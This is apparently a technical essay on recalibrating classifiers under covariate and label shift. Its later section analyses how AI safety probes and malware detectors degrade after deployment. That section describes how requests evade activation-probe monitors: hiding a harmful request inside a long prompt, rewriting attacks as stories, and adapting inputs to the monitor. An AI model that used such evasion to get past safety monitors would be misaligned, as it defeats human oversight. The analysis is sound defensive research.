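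Correcting the probabilities is useful even when it leaves the ranking unchanged. If a missed fraud costs 19 times as much as a needless check, a team should check every transaction with more than a 5% chance of fraud, which requires accurate probabilities. Flores, Smith and colleagues warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) that the AUC measures the ideally calibrated version of a score, so a classifier with a good AUC can still give bad probabilities. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. A classifier that gives every target case a probability of 0.425 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5.

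### Isotonic regression and free mappings

*Isotonic regression* allows any mapping that never decreases. The usual algorithm sorts the cases by score and computes the share of positives at each score. If a higher score has a smaller share than the score below it, the algorithm merges the two and assigns both their combined share. It repeats this until the share never falls as the score rises.

With target labels in the three-value example, the shares of positives are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, from the lowest score to the highest. The last two are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them at 0.45. Cases with x = 1 and x = 2 now tie, which halves the ranking regret and raises the AUC from 0.422 to 0.546.

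This merging is equivalent to taking the convex hull of the ROC curve, as Flores and colleagues note. The target curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.55, 0.32) and (0.86, 0.95) to (1, 1). The point (0.55, 0.32) lies below the straight line between its neighbours, so merging replaces the dip with that line.

Isotonic regression cannot lower the AUC on the data used to fit it, but it can worsen the ranking of new cases. Some scores appear to be in the wrong order in the fitting data only by chance, and merging them discards a correct order. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) tested isotonic regression on 11 public datasets, and the average area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.668 to 0.662. This curve plots the share of flagged cases that are positive against the share of positives found, so it gives more weight to the top of the list than the ROC curve does.

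If we also allow the mapping to decrease, it can replace each score with that score's observed frequency. The three scores become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, and the AUC reaches the best possible value, 0.670.

This works only because the three values of x still have different scores. If the classifier output only whether its probability was above 0.4, x = 1 and x = 2 would have the same score. Any mapping would then give them the same new score, and the AUC could not exceed 0.546. In *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, Tasche (2025) shows that, in general, a transformation of the score can equal the true class probability only if the score is as informative about the label as all the inputs together. A misspecified model with many inputs will rarely meet this condition.

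### Why calibration breaks after a shift

PAPE, the method for estimating AUC without target labels, has to account for cases that share a score but have different true probabilities. When covariate shift changes the proportions of these cases, the correct probability for that score changes too. This can happen with a misspecified model, but not if the score equals the true probability η(x).

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, showed this on simulated data with a deliberately misspecified neural network. They recalibrated its scores by isotonic regression on source labels. Among source cases with recalibrated scores between 0.7 and 0.8, 70% to 80% were positive, as they should be, but nearly all target cases in that range were positive.

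The three-value example has a milder version of this problem. Isotonic regression on source labels merges x = 1 and x = 2 and gives both a score of 0.55, because 82% of the merged source cases have x = 1. In the target only half do, so the correct score is 0.45.

Pampari and Ermon correct this by weighting the recalibration. Under covariate shift, the calibration loss on the target equals the source average of w(x) times the loss, as with the training loss. We therefore hold out some labelled source cases, estimate their importance weights using unlabelled target cases, and fit the recalibration with those weights. In the three-value example, weighted isotonic regression merges the two values at 0.45.

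Pampari and Ermon measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. In one test on photographs of two kinds of object, the ratio of the classes was 1 to 4 in the source and 4 to 1 in the target, and the weights were known exactly. The error was 0.163 with unweighted Platt scaling, 0.040 with weights and 0.037 with target labels. They call this covariate shift, but changing only the share of each class is label shift. The test shows that weighting works with correct weights, but gives little evidence about how well we can estimate them.

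They also ran 20 tests with estimated weights, such as training on one set of handwritten digits and testing on another. These are our counts from their results:

| comparison | tests with a lower calibration error |
|---|---|
| unweighted Platt scaling against no recalibration | 9 of 20 |
| weighted Platt scaling against no recalibration | 13 of 20 |
| weighted against unweighted Platt scaling | 18 of 20 |
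| weighted against unweighted temperature scaling | 11 of 20 |

Recalibrating on unweighted source labels made results worse overall in 11 of the tests. Weights helped Platt scaling much more consistently than temperature scaling, which only divides the log odds by a positive number. In further experiments, weighted recalibration sometimes did worse than unweighted recalibration when there were few labelled cases, and worse than no recalibration when the weights were noisy.

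*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) also applies importance weighting to calibration. PAPE later combined weighted recalibration with a free mapping. Pampari and Ermon did not measure ranking. Temperature scaling cannot change the order of the scores in a two-class problem.

### When only the share of positives is known

A bank may have an estimate of how many of its current borrowers will default, but no way yet to know which ones. Suppose the share of positives is p in the source and q in the target. Under label shift,

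target odds = source odds · [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]

Correcting for a new default rate multiplies every case's odds of default by the same factor, so the ranking does not change. If the default rate rises from 1% to 5%, the factor is 5.2, and a predicted 10% chance of default becomes 37%.

The formula can also undo class balancing. Flores and colleagues note that developers intentionally train many medical scores on more balanced classes than doctors see in practice.

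Under covariate shift, the formula can make the probabilities worse. In the three-value example, the share of positives rises from 39% to 42.5%, so the formula multiplies all the odds by 1.16. The average predicted probability in the target, already too high at 0.52, rises to 0.55.

We could instead choose a transformation that makes the average predicted probability equal q. Tasche shows that this problem has no unique answer, and compares several methods:

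- *Capped scaling* multiplies every probability by the same number and replaces any result above 1 with 1.
- *Factorizable joint shift* multiplies all the odds by whatever factor gives the right average. It assumes that the density of each input-label pair changes by a factor for the input times a factor for the label.
- *Quasi moment matching* uses a curve with two parameters, such as Platt scaling, and chooses them to match both q and the source AUC.

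The last method has no target labels, so it can't compute the target AUC directly. Instead, it uses the AUC that the target would have if the recalibrated probabilities were true. Another version assumes the ROC curve has the shape produced by normally distributed scores with equal spread in both classes. The source AUC then determines how far apart the classes are. This version also needs the score distribution of the target's negatives. It starts by treating all target cases as negatives, then repeatedly calculates their probabilities and uses these to improve the estimated distribution.

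We can apply all three methods to the three-value example with q = 0.425.

| method | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| capped scaling | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| factorizable joint shift | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| quasi moment matching (logistic curve on the log odds) | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| true class probability | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Every row has the right average in the target, but the first three keep the old order, so their real AUC is 0.422. The third also assumes the AUC is still 0.651, as in the source.

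Tasche tested eight methods on an artificial credit example with 17 score levels, where the default rate rose from 1% to 5%. The source AUC was 0.802. The last column gives the average square root of the recalibrated probabilities, which stands in for the formulas that determine how much capital a bank must hold.

| method | average probability | implied AUC | average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
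| capped scaling | 5.0% | 0.950 | 0.132 |
| label-shift formula | 6.0% | 0.930 | 0.160 |
| factorizable joint shift | 5.0% | 0.932 | 0.142 |
| Platt scaling with matched AUC | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.179 |
| four other matching methods | 4.9–5.0% | 0.799–0.803 | 0.191–0.192 |

The label-shift formula missed the target of 5% because the target scores did not fit the label-shift assumption. Tasche favours matching the AUC because this spreads the probabilities less widely. Their average square root is then higher, which gives a more cautious estimate of the capital needed. The implied AUCs differ because the methods make different assumptions about the same scores, so the differences do not show that any method ranks borrowers better.

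### Corrections that use the inputs

A recalibration that uses the inputs as well as the score can correct cases with the same score differently, and so change their order. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires scores to be calibrated within many groups at once, and the groups may overlap. In each group, about 30% of the cases with scores near 0.3 should be positive.

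For example, isotonic regression on target labels gave both x = 1 and x = 2 a score of 0.45. This score is calibrated overall, but not among cases with x = 2, where only 30% are positive. Correcting the scores within each group would make them differ again.

Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, describe a general algorithm that covers most earlier versions:

1. On labelled cases, subtract each label from the current score to get the error.
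2. Train a simple model, the *auditor*, to predict these errors from the inputs and the current score. It can be a set of group averages, a linear regression or a decision tree.
3. On validation cases, measure how strongly the predicted errors are related to the actual ones. Stop if the relation is weaker than a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, subtract a multiple of the predicted errors from the scores and return to step 1.

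Suppose we run this on source labels in the three-value example, with an auditor that can correct one value of x at a time. It starts with x = 2, where the score is 0.34 too high. After a full correction there, the three scores are 0.28, 0.45 and 0.30. The order from highest to lowest is now 1, 2, 0, so the target AUC is 0.670 after one round. Two more rounds make the probabilities exact. This requires labelled source cases at x = 2 but no target data.

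The auditor can fix the ranking in this example because it adds the bend that a straight line lacks. If it could only add another straight line, the model would still be misspecified. Ye and Li prove that, under certain conditions, the loss of the corrected scores approaches the lowest loss reachable by adding the auditor's functions to the original classifier.

### Preparing for an unknown target

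Importance weighting must be redone for every new target. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) proposed correcting a predictor once, on source data, so that it suits many possible targets. *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes the aim as keeping the bias in the estimated average outcome small across a broad class of unknown shifts.

The argument uses the importance weights without estimating them. The average error in the target is the source average of w(x) times the error. If the auditor has checked a function proportional to w(x) and found almost no relation to the errors, the average error in the target must be small. *HappyMap* (2023) states that the target's weight function must belong to the class of functions checked. Ye and Li extend the result to weights that are only close to that class, with an error that grows with their distance from it.

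Large weights are still a problem. Let ε be the largest source average of the error times a function, among functions in the class whose average square is 1. Then the average error in the target is at most ε · √E[w²]. In the three-value example, √E[w²] is 1.58. For two normal distributions with equal spread and means three standard deviations apart, it is about 90, which makes the bound too loose to be much use.

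Accurate averages also do not guarantee a good ranking. Suppose the scores in the three-value example were 0.47, 0.27 and 0.57. Their average would be exactly right in the source, in the target and in any mixture of the two. But they would rank x = 1, the riskiest value, last. The target AUC would be 0.348, lower than the original classifier's.

These scores satisfy *multi-accuracy*, a weaker condition than multicalibration that requires the average error to be small in each group but not at each score. HappyMap notes that this is enough for Kim and colleagues' result about averages. Multicalibration would rule out the mistake here because it also requires the average error to be small at each score within a group, and each value of x has its own score.

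### Ranking results at Meta

MCGrad, an algorithm by Tax and colleagues, is used on hundreds of models at Meta. Its auditor is a set of boosted decision trees that receives the inputs and the current score, so users don't have to define groups. Each round adds the trees' output to the log odds and rescales the result, and the next round starts from the new scores. Training stops when the loss on held-out cases stops falling. If the first round increases that loss, MCGrad keeps the original scores.

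On one Meta platform, Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with Platt scaling on 27 models, all boosted trees. The area under the precision-recall curve was higher with MCGrad for 24 models and not noticeably different for the other three. In the four most recent comparisons, the only ones with exact figures available, the gains ranged from 1.4% to 33.4%. Platt scaling with a positive slope a cannot change how cases are ranked, so these gains must come from MCGrad's reordering of the cases.

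MCGrad was tested on 120 models on a second platform and compared with the unmodified production models. It raised the AUC for 80.2% of them, usually by very little.

| measure | change at the best 10% mark | median change | change at the worst 10% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | +3.15% | +0.17% | −0.20% |
| area under the precision-recall curve | +3.58% | +0.32% | −2.07% |
| expected calibration error | −93.9% | −53.8% | +7.6% |

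For the median model, MCGrad more than halved the calibration error but hardly changed the ranking. A second round of tests on 65 models gave a similar median gain in AUC, 0.16%.

On the 11 public datasets, where the original model was logistic regression, MCGrad improved the area under the precision-recall curve by 8.1% on average. MCGrad added a far more flexible model, running for up to 35 rounds with up to 94 trees in each. Tax and colleagues did not compare MCGrad with boosted trees trained directly on the labels, so the gain may have little to do with multicalibration itself.

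None of these tests isolates covariate shift. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and found that mistakes in setting up the data, such as using training and test sets that clearly came from different populations, explained most cases.

### Few labels, the wrong groups and overfitting

A free mapping needs enough target labels at every score. With 100 target labels in the three-value example, we would expect 45 each at x = 1 and x = 2 but only 10 at x = 0. Ranked by observed frequency, x = 1 would almost always come above x = 2, but x = 0 would wrongly come above x = 2 in about a quarter of samples. With hundreds of different scores, many would have no labels, so we would have to smooth the mapping or use fewer score levels.

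Multicalibration can fail when the groups are too broad. Suppose the auditor treats x = 1 and x = 2 as one group and does not separate their scores. Their scores are too low by 0.06 on average in the source, so the auditor adds 0.06 to both. This corrects the group's average, but x = 2 still ranks above x = 1.

Ye and Li found the same kind of failure in a simulation with five continuous inputs and two binary inputs that defined demographic groups. When neither the auditor nor the original model could use the binary inputs, correction hardly reduced the groups' average errors, even with decision trees. Dividing the scores into more levels also made little difference. In a separate test on covariate shifts that followed curved patterns, trees reduced the errors much more than linear or constant corrections, so they recommend trees when the likely shift is unknown. They measured average bias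 and squared error in these tests, but not ranking.

A flexible auditor can also fit noise. In Ye and Li's simulations, the overall loss fell and then rose as corrections accumulated, and cross-validation was a reliable way to choose when to stop. Using more groups and score levels improved calibration but sometimes slightly increased the overall loss. In Tax and colleagues' public tests, an implementation of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original algorithm lowered the average area under the precision-recall curve by 5%.

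When the current score is an input, a tree can overfit by separating a small group of low-scoring cases that happen to be all negative and pushing their probabilities towards zero. MCGrad prevents this by requiring the sum of f(1 − f) over the cases in each final group to be at least 20, where f is the current probability. A group therefore needs at least 80 cases if their probabilities are 50%, and about 2,000 if they are 1%.

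Early stopping protects the ranking only if the held-out cases resemble the target. Under covariate shift, we can weight those cases to match the target, as in importance-weighted cross-validation. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad can still make predictions worse if the relationship between inputs and labels changes later.

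## Safety and security classifiers after deployment

Companies that run AI chatbots use classifiers to detect dangerous requests, and antivirus firms use them to detect malicious software. Developers train these classifiers on curated or synthetic examples, often with nearly as many positives as negatives, and then use them on live traffic, where positives are rare. Many of the classifiers are also very simple. A *linear probe*, for example, scores a text by a weighted sum of a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing the text. The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes its activations anyway.

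Recent tests found large losses on unfamiliar data, but the simple form of the models explains only some of them.

### Prompts from unseen datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes to recognize malicious prompts. Malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or other data that an AI agent processes). The 18 datasets contained 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin tested the probes with ordinary cross-validation, which puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and the test data. Fomin also left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out.

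| language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Most of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can do well in cross-validation by recognizing where a prompt came from, which doesn't help with a new dataset. With Llama, the probe flagged 91% of the prompts in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench when each dataset was left out of training, although both are collections of harmful requests.

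Part of the fall in AUC may come from pooling scores from different probes, one for each dataset. These scores may not be comparable, as with separately trained strata, and Fomin notes that the best threshold varied widely from probe to probe.

A small neural network trained on the same Llama activations was more flexible than the linear probe but had a lower AUC on unseen datasets (0.841, compared with 0.912). The probe's linear form was therefore not the main problem here.

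Fomin tried seven fixes, which changed accuracy on unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy the most, probably because those directions also carry information about danger. Weighting each dataset in inverse proportion to its size lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. These weights differ from importance weights because the size of a source dataset is unrelated to how common its prompts are in the target. Importance weights might not have helped either. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its activations 89% of the time, so few source prompts closely resemble those in a new dataset, and those few would get nearly all the weight.

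Changing the probe's input worked better, and it improved the ranking itself rather than just recalibrating the scores. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds a short instruction after the user's message that asks the language model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe is applied at the end of this instruction, which is then discarded so that the answer to the user stays the same. On nine datasets, each left out of training in turn, the AUC rose by an average of 3.8 points with Llama, 3.2 with Gemma and 0.6 with Qwen, where it was already high. For HarmBench with Llama, it rose from 0.81 to 0.91. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well as "malicious" and "benign".

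### Attacks hidden in long prompts

The form of the probe mattered much more in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker can put a harmful request next to several code repositories.

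A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens cannot reliably detect a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +5 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. A 100-token request averages +5 on its own, but adding 99,900 tokens of code lowers the average to −0.994, almost the same as the −1 for code alone. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens would still be +5. But harmless text is also more likely to produce at least one high score in a longer prompt, so using the maximum can cause false alarms.

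The table shows error rates for five probes, with thresholds chosen on short prompts.

| probe | short attacks missed | long attacks missed | harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| attention (learns which tokens to weight) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
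| highest single tokens, 20 scores added | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

Training on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The ten-token windows did nearly as well without any long training examples.

These error rates depend on the threshold as well as the ranking. The window probe still ranks long prompts well. Every attack above its threshold outranks every harmless prompt below it, so its AUC is at least 0.970 × 0.988, or about 0.96. The linear probe's error rates are compatible with almost any AUC, so its failure could be partly due to the threshold.

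Kramár and colleagues also passed uncertain cases to a second classifier, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using the probe for the clear cases and Flash for the other 8% gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide. Their error measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

### Malware after the training years

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They described each app by 4,561 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. They trained classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for testing, and also tested on later years.

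| | 2013–14 | 2016–17 | 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear classifier: AUC | 0.989 | 0.752 | 0.791 |
| linear classifier: malware found | 95% | 44% | 30% |
| linear classifier: harmless apps flagged | 4.1% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| boosted trees: AUC | 0.996 | 0.741 | 0.780 |
| boosted trees: malware found | 98% | 49% | 36% |

The boosted trees lost about as much AUC as the linear classifier, so their flexibility did not prevent the loss. The figures also varied a lot from year to year within the two later periods.

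Between those periods, the linear classifier's AUC rose slightly while the share of malware it found fell from 44% to 30%. Harmless apps also became less likely to score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the malware but would not restore the 2014 ranking.

The same distinction matters for remedies. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) combined features like these with records of what each app does when it runs and a map of which functions in its code call each other. For boosted trees trained on 2013 apps and tested on apps from 2018 to 2025, the extra features raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.48. AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.79, a small change compared with the variation between years. The extra features therefore improved decisions at the threshold, but there was no sign that they improved the ranking.

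With the permission-type features, a method that labels 400 new apps a month and retrains the classifier scored 96, 87 and 71 out of 100 for 2014, 2016–17 and 2018–25. The results table doesn't name the measure. If it is F1, retraining helped a great deal, since a linear classifier without retraining had F1 scores of 44 and 33 in the two later periods.

Haque and colleagues suggest that false alarms stayed rare because harmless apps changed less than malware, but Kamol and colleagues measured harmless apps moving further from their 2013 features than malware did. Even a large change in harmless apps need not cause false alarms if it doesn't make them look more like malware.

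Another option is to avoid training on old malware. *Moirae* (2026) uses AI agents to run and examine each app. On apps from 2017 to 2021, its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%, while the accuracy of a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. However, *Moirae* found only about 77% of malware in 2021, because some malicious behaviour doesn't occur during a test run.

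### What a fixed review budget finds

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts to find conversations that could lead to serious harm. On six outside datasets, the average AUC was 0.92, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes conversations.

Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so about 98% of the flags at this threshold would be correct. Suppose instead that a company handles 100,000 conversations a day and 100 of them are high-stakes. The same threshold would flag 43 of these and 999 others, so only 4% of the flags would be correct. Live traffic would probably also be harder to classify, because McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from their test data.

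A shift can make the top of the list much worse while hardly changing the AUC. Suppose the company's reviewers can read 200 of the 100,000 conversations. The conversations fall into three kinds, which the classifier ranks in the order shown, with a random order within each kind.

| kind of conversation | share that are dangerous | number before | number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| exercises from security courses | 0% | 20 | 1,000 |
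| explicit requests for attacks | 80% | 100 | 100 |
| everything else | 0.02% | 99,880 | 98,900 |

At first, the reviewers read the 20 exercises, all 100 explicit requests and 80 other conversations. They find 80 of the day's roughly 100 dangerous conversations. Then a university starts a large security course. The reviewers now read 200 exercises and find no dangerous conversations, even though the AUC has only fallen from 0.900 to 0.891.

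This is a pure covariate shift. The AUC barely changes because the 980 extra exercises are only 1% of the harmless conversations, so they cannot lower it by more than about 0.01. Reviewers would have to read 1,100 conversations instead of 120 to find the same 80 cases without correcting the ranking. The share of dangerous conversations found at a 1% false positive rate falls from 80% to zero, so measuring it would reveal the problem.

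A detector that raises no false alarms in testing can still raise too many after deployment. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of training, with no false alarms. However, the task is narrow, and each test had only about 1,000 harmless prompts. With no false alarms in 1,000 prompts, the true rate could still be up to about 0.3%, or 300 a day in our example, which is more than the reviewers can read.

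McKenzie and colleagues found that training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probe's ranking. With more examples, the probe did better than a 70-billion-parameter language model prompted to judge each conversation. They also used a smaller fine-tuned model as a second classifier for uncertain cases. Running it on the 40% of conversations with probe scores closest to the median gave about the same AUC as running it on all of them. Selecting conversations near the median suits data that are half positive. When one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, those near the median are almost all harmless, so it would be better to send the highest-scoring ones to the second classifier.

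### When attackers choose the inputs

The security course changed only how common each kind of conversation was. Attackers can also change how dangerous a kind of conversation is, which breaks the covariate-shift assumption.

Suppose the source contains 10,000 requests for stories about hackers, and 10 of them are disguised requests for a working attack. Attackers learn that such requests get low scores and send 1,000 more. Now 1,010 of the 11,000 requests are dangerous, so the share has risen from 0.1% to 9.2%. If the classifier's inputs do not distinguish the disguised requests from the others, η(x) has risen 92-fold for this input, while its importance weight is only about 1.1. Reweighting would increase the influence of the old labels by 10%, but the risk estimated from them would still be 0.1%. Strata based on propensity scores, weighted recalibration and estimates of AUC without target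 labels fail for the same reason.

A short list of an app's features leaves out much of what the app does, and the text of a prompt may not reveal what the user intends. Attackers may therefore change how often a given input is dangerous, as well as how common it is, which would violate covariate shift. If the inputs contained everything that makes an app or prompt dangerous, attackers could change only how common each input is, and covariate shift would hold.

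Disguising attacks can be easy. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite short attack requests as stories, and checked that the answers were still harmful. The ten-token window probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, compared with 9% of the originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%, up from 9%. A second classifier can therefore help, but only with cases the probe passes on, which exclude disguised attacks it has confidently scored as harmless. Sending a small random sample of low-scoring cases to reviewers would provide labels where the probe makes these mistakes.

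Retraining on those labels would help until attackers found new ways to disguise their inputs. Unlike an ordinary shift, this one depends on the classifier, because attackers look for inputs that it ranks too low. Kramár and colleagues report that none of their remedies greatly reduced the success of attacks adapted to the classifier.

New attacks can also lie outside the source distribution, which violates the overlap assumption. Fomin's probe found 71% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when each dataset was left out of training separately, but only 45% when both were left out. Leaving out both jailbreak datasets made almost no difference, so some new categories resemble known ones closely enough for the probe to detect them. When a new attack does not resemble known ones, weighting and stratification have no relevant labelled cases to use. A different model form can still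 help if it captures what old and new attacks have in common, as the ten-token windows did for long prompts. Otherwise, someone has to label examples of the new attack.

Finally, the definition of a positive can change. Haque and colleagues count an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flag it. Raising that threshold to ten would remove 58% of the malware in their data. If an antivirus firm began to treat the removed apps as harmless, any remedy that uses the old labels would optimize for the wrong ranking, even if its weights were accurate. This is the easiest of the three problems to fix, because the old inputs can be relabeled and reused. Both malware datasets record how many antivirus programs flagged each app, so applying a stricter rule requires no new data. For prompts, a change of policy usually requires judging the old examples again.
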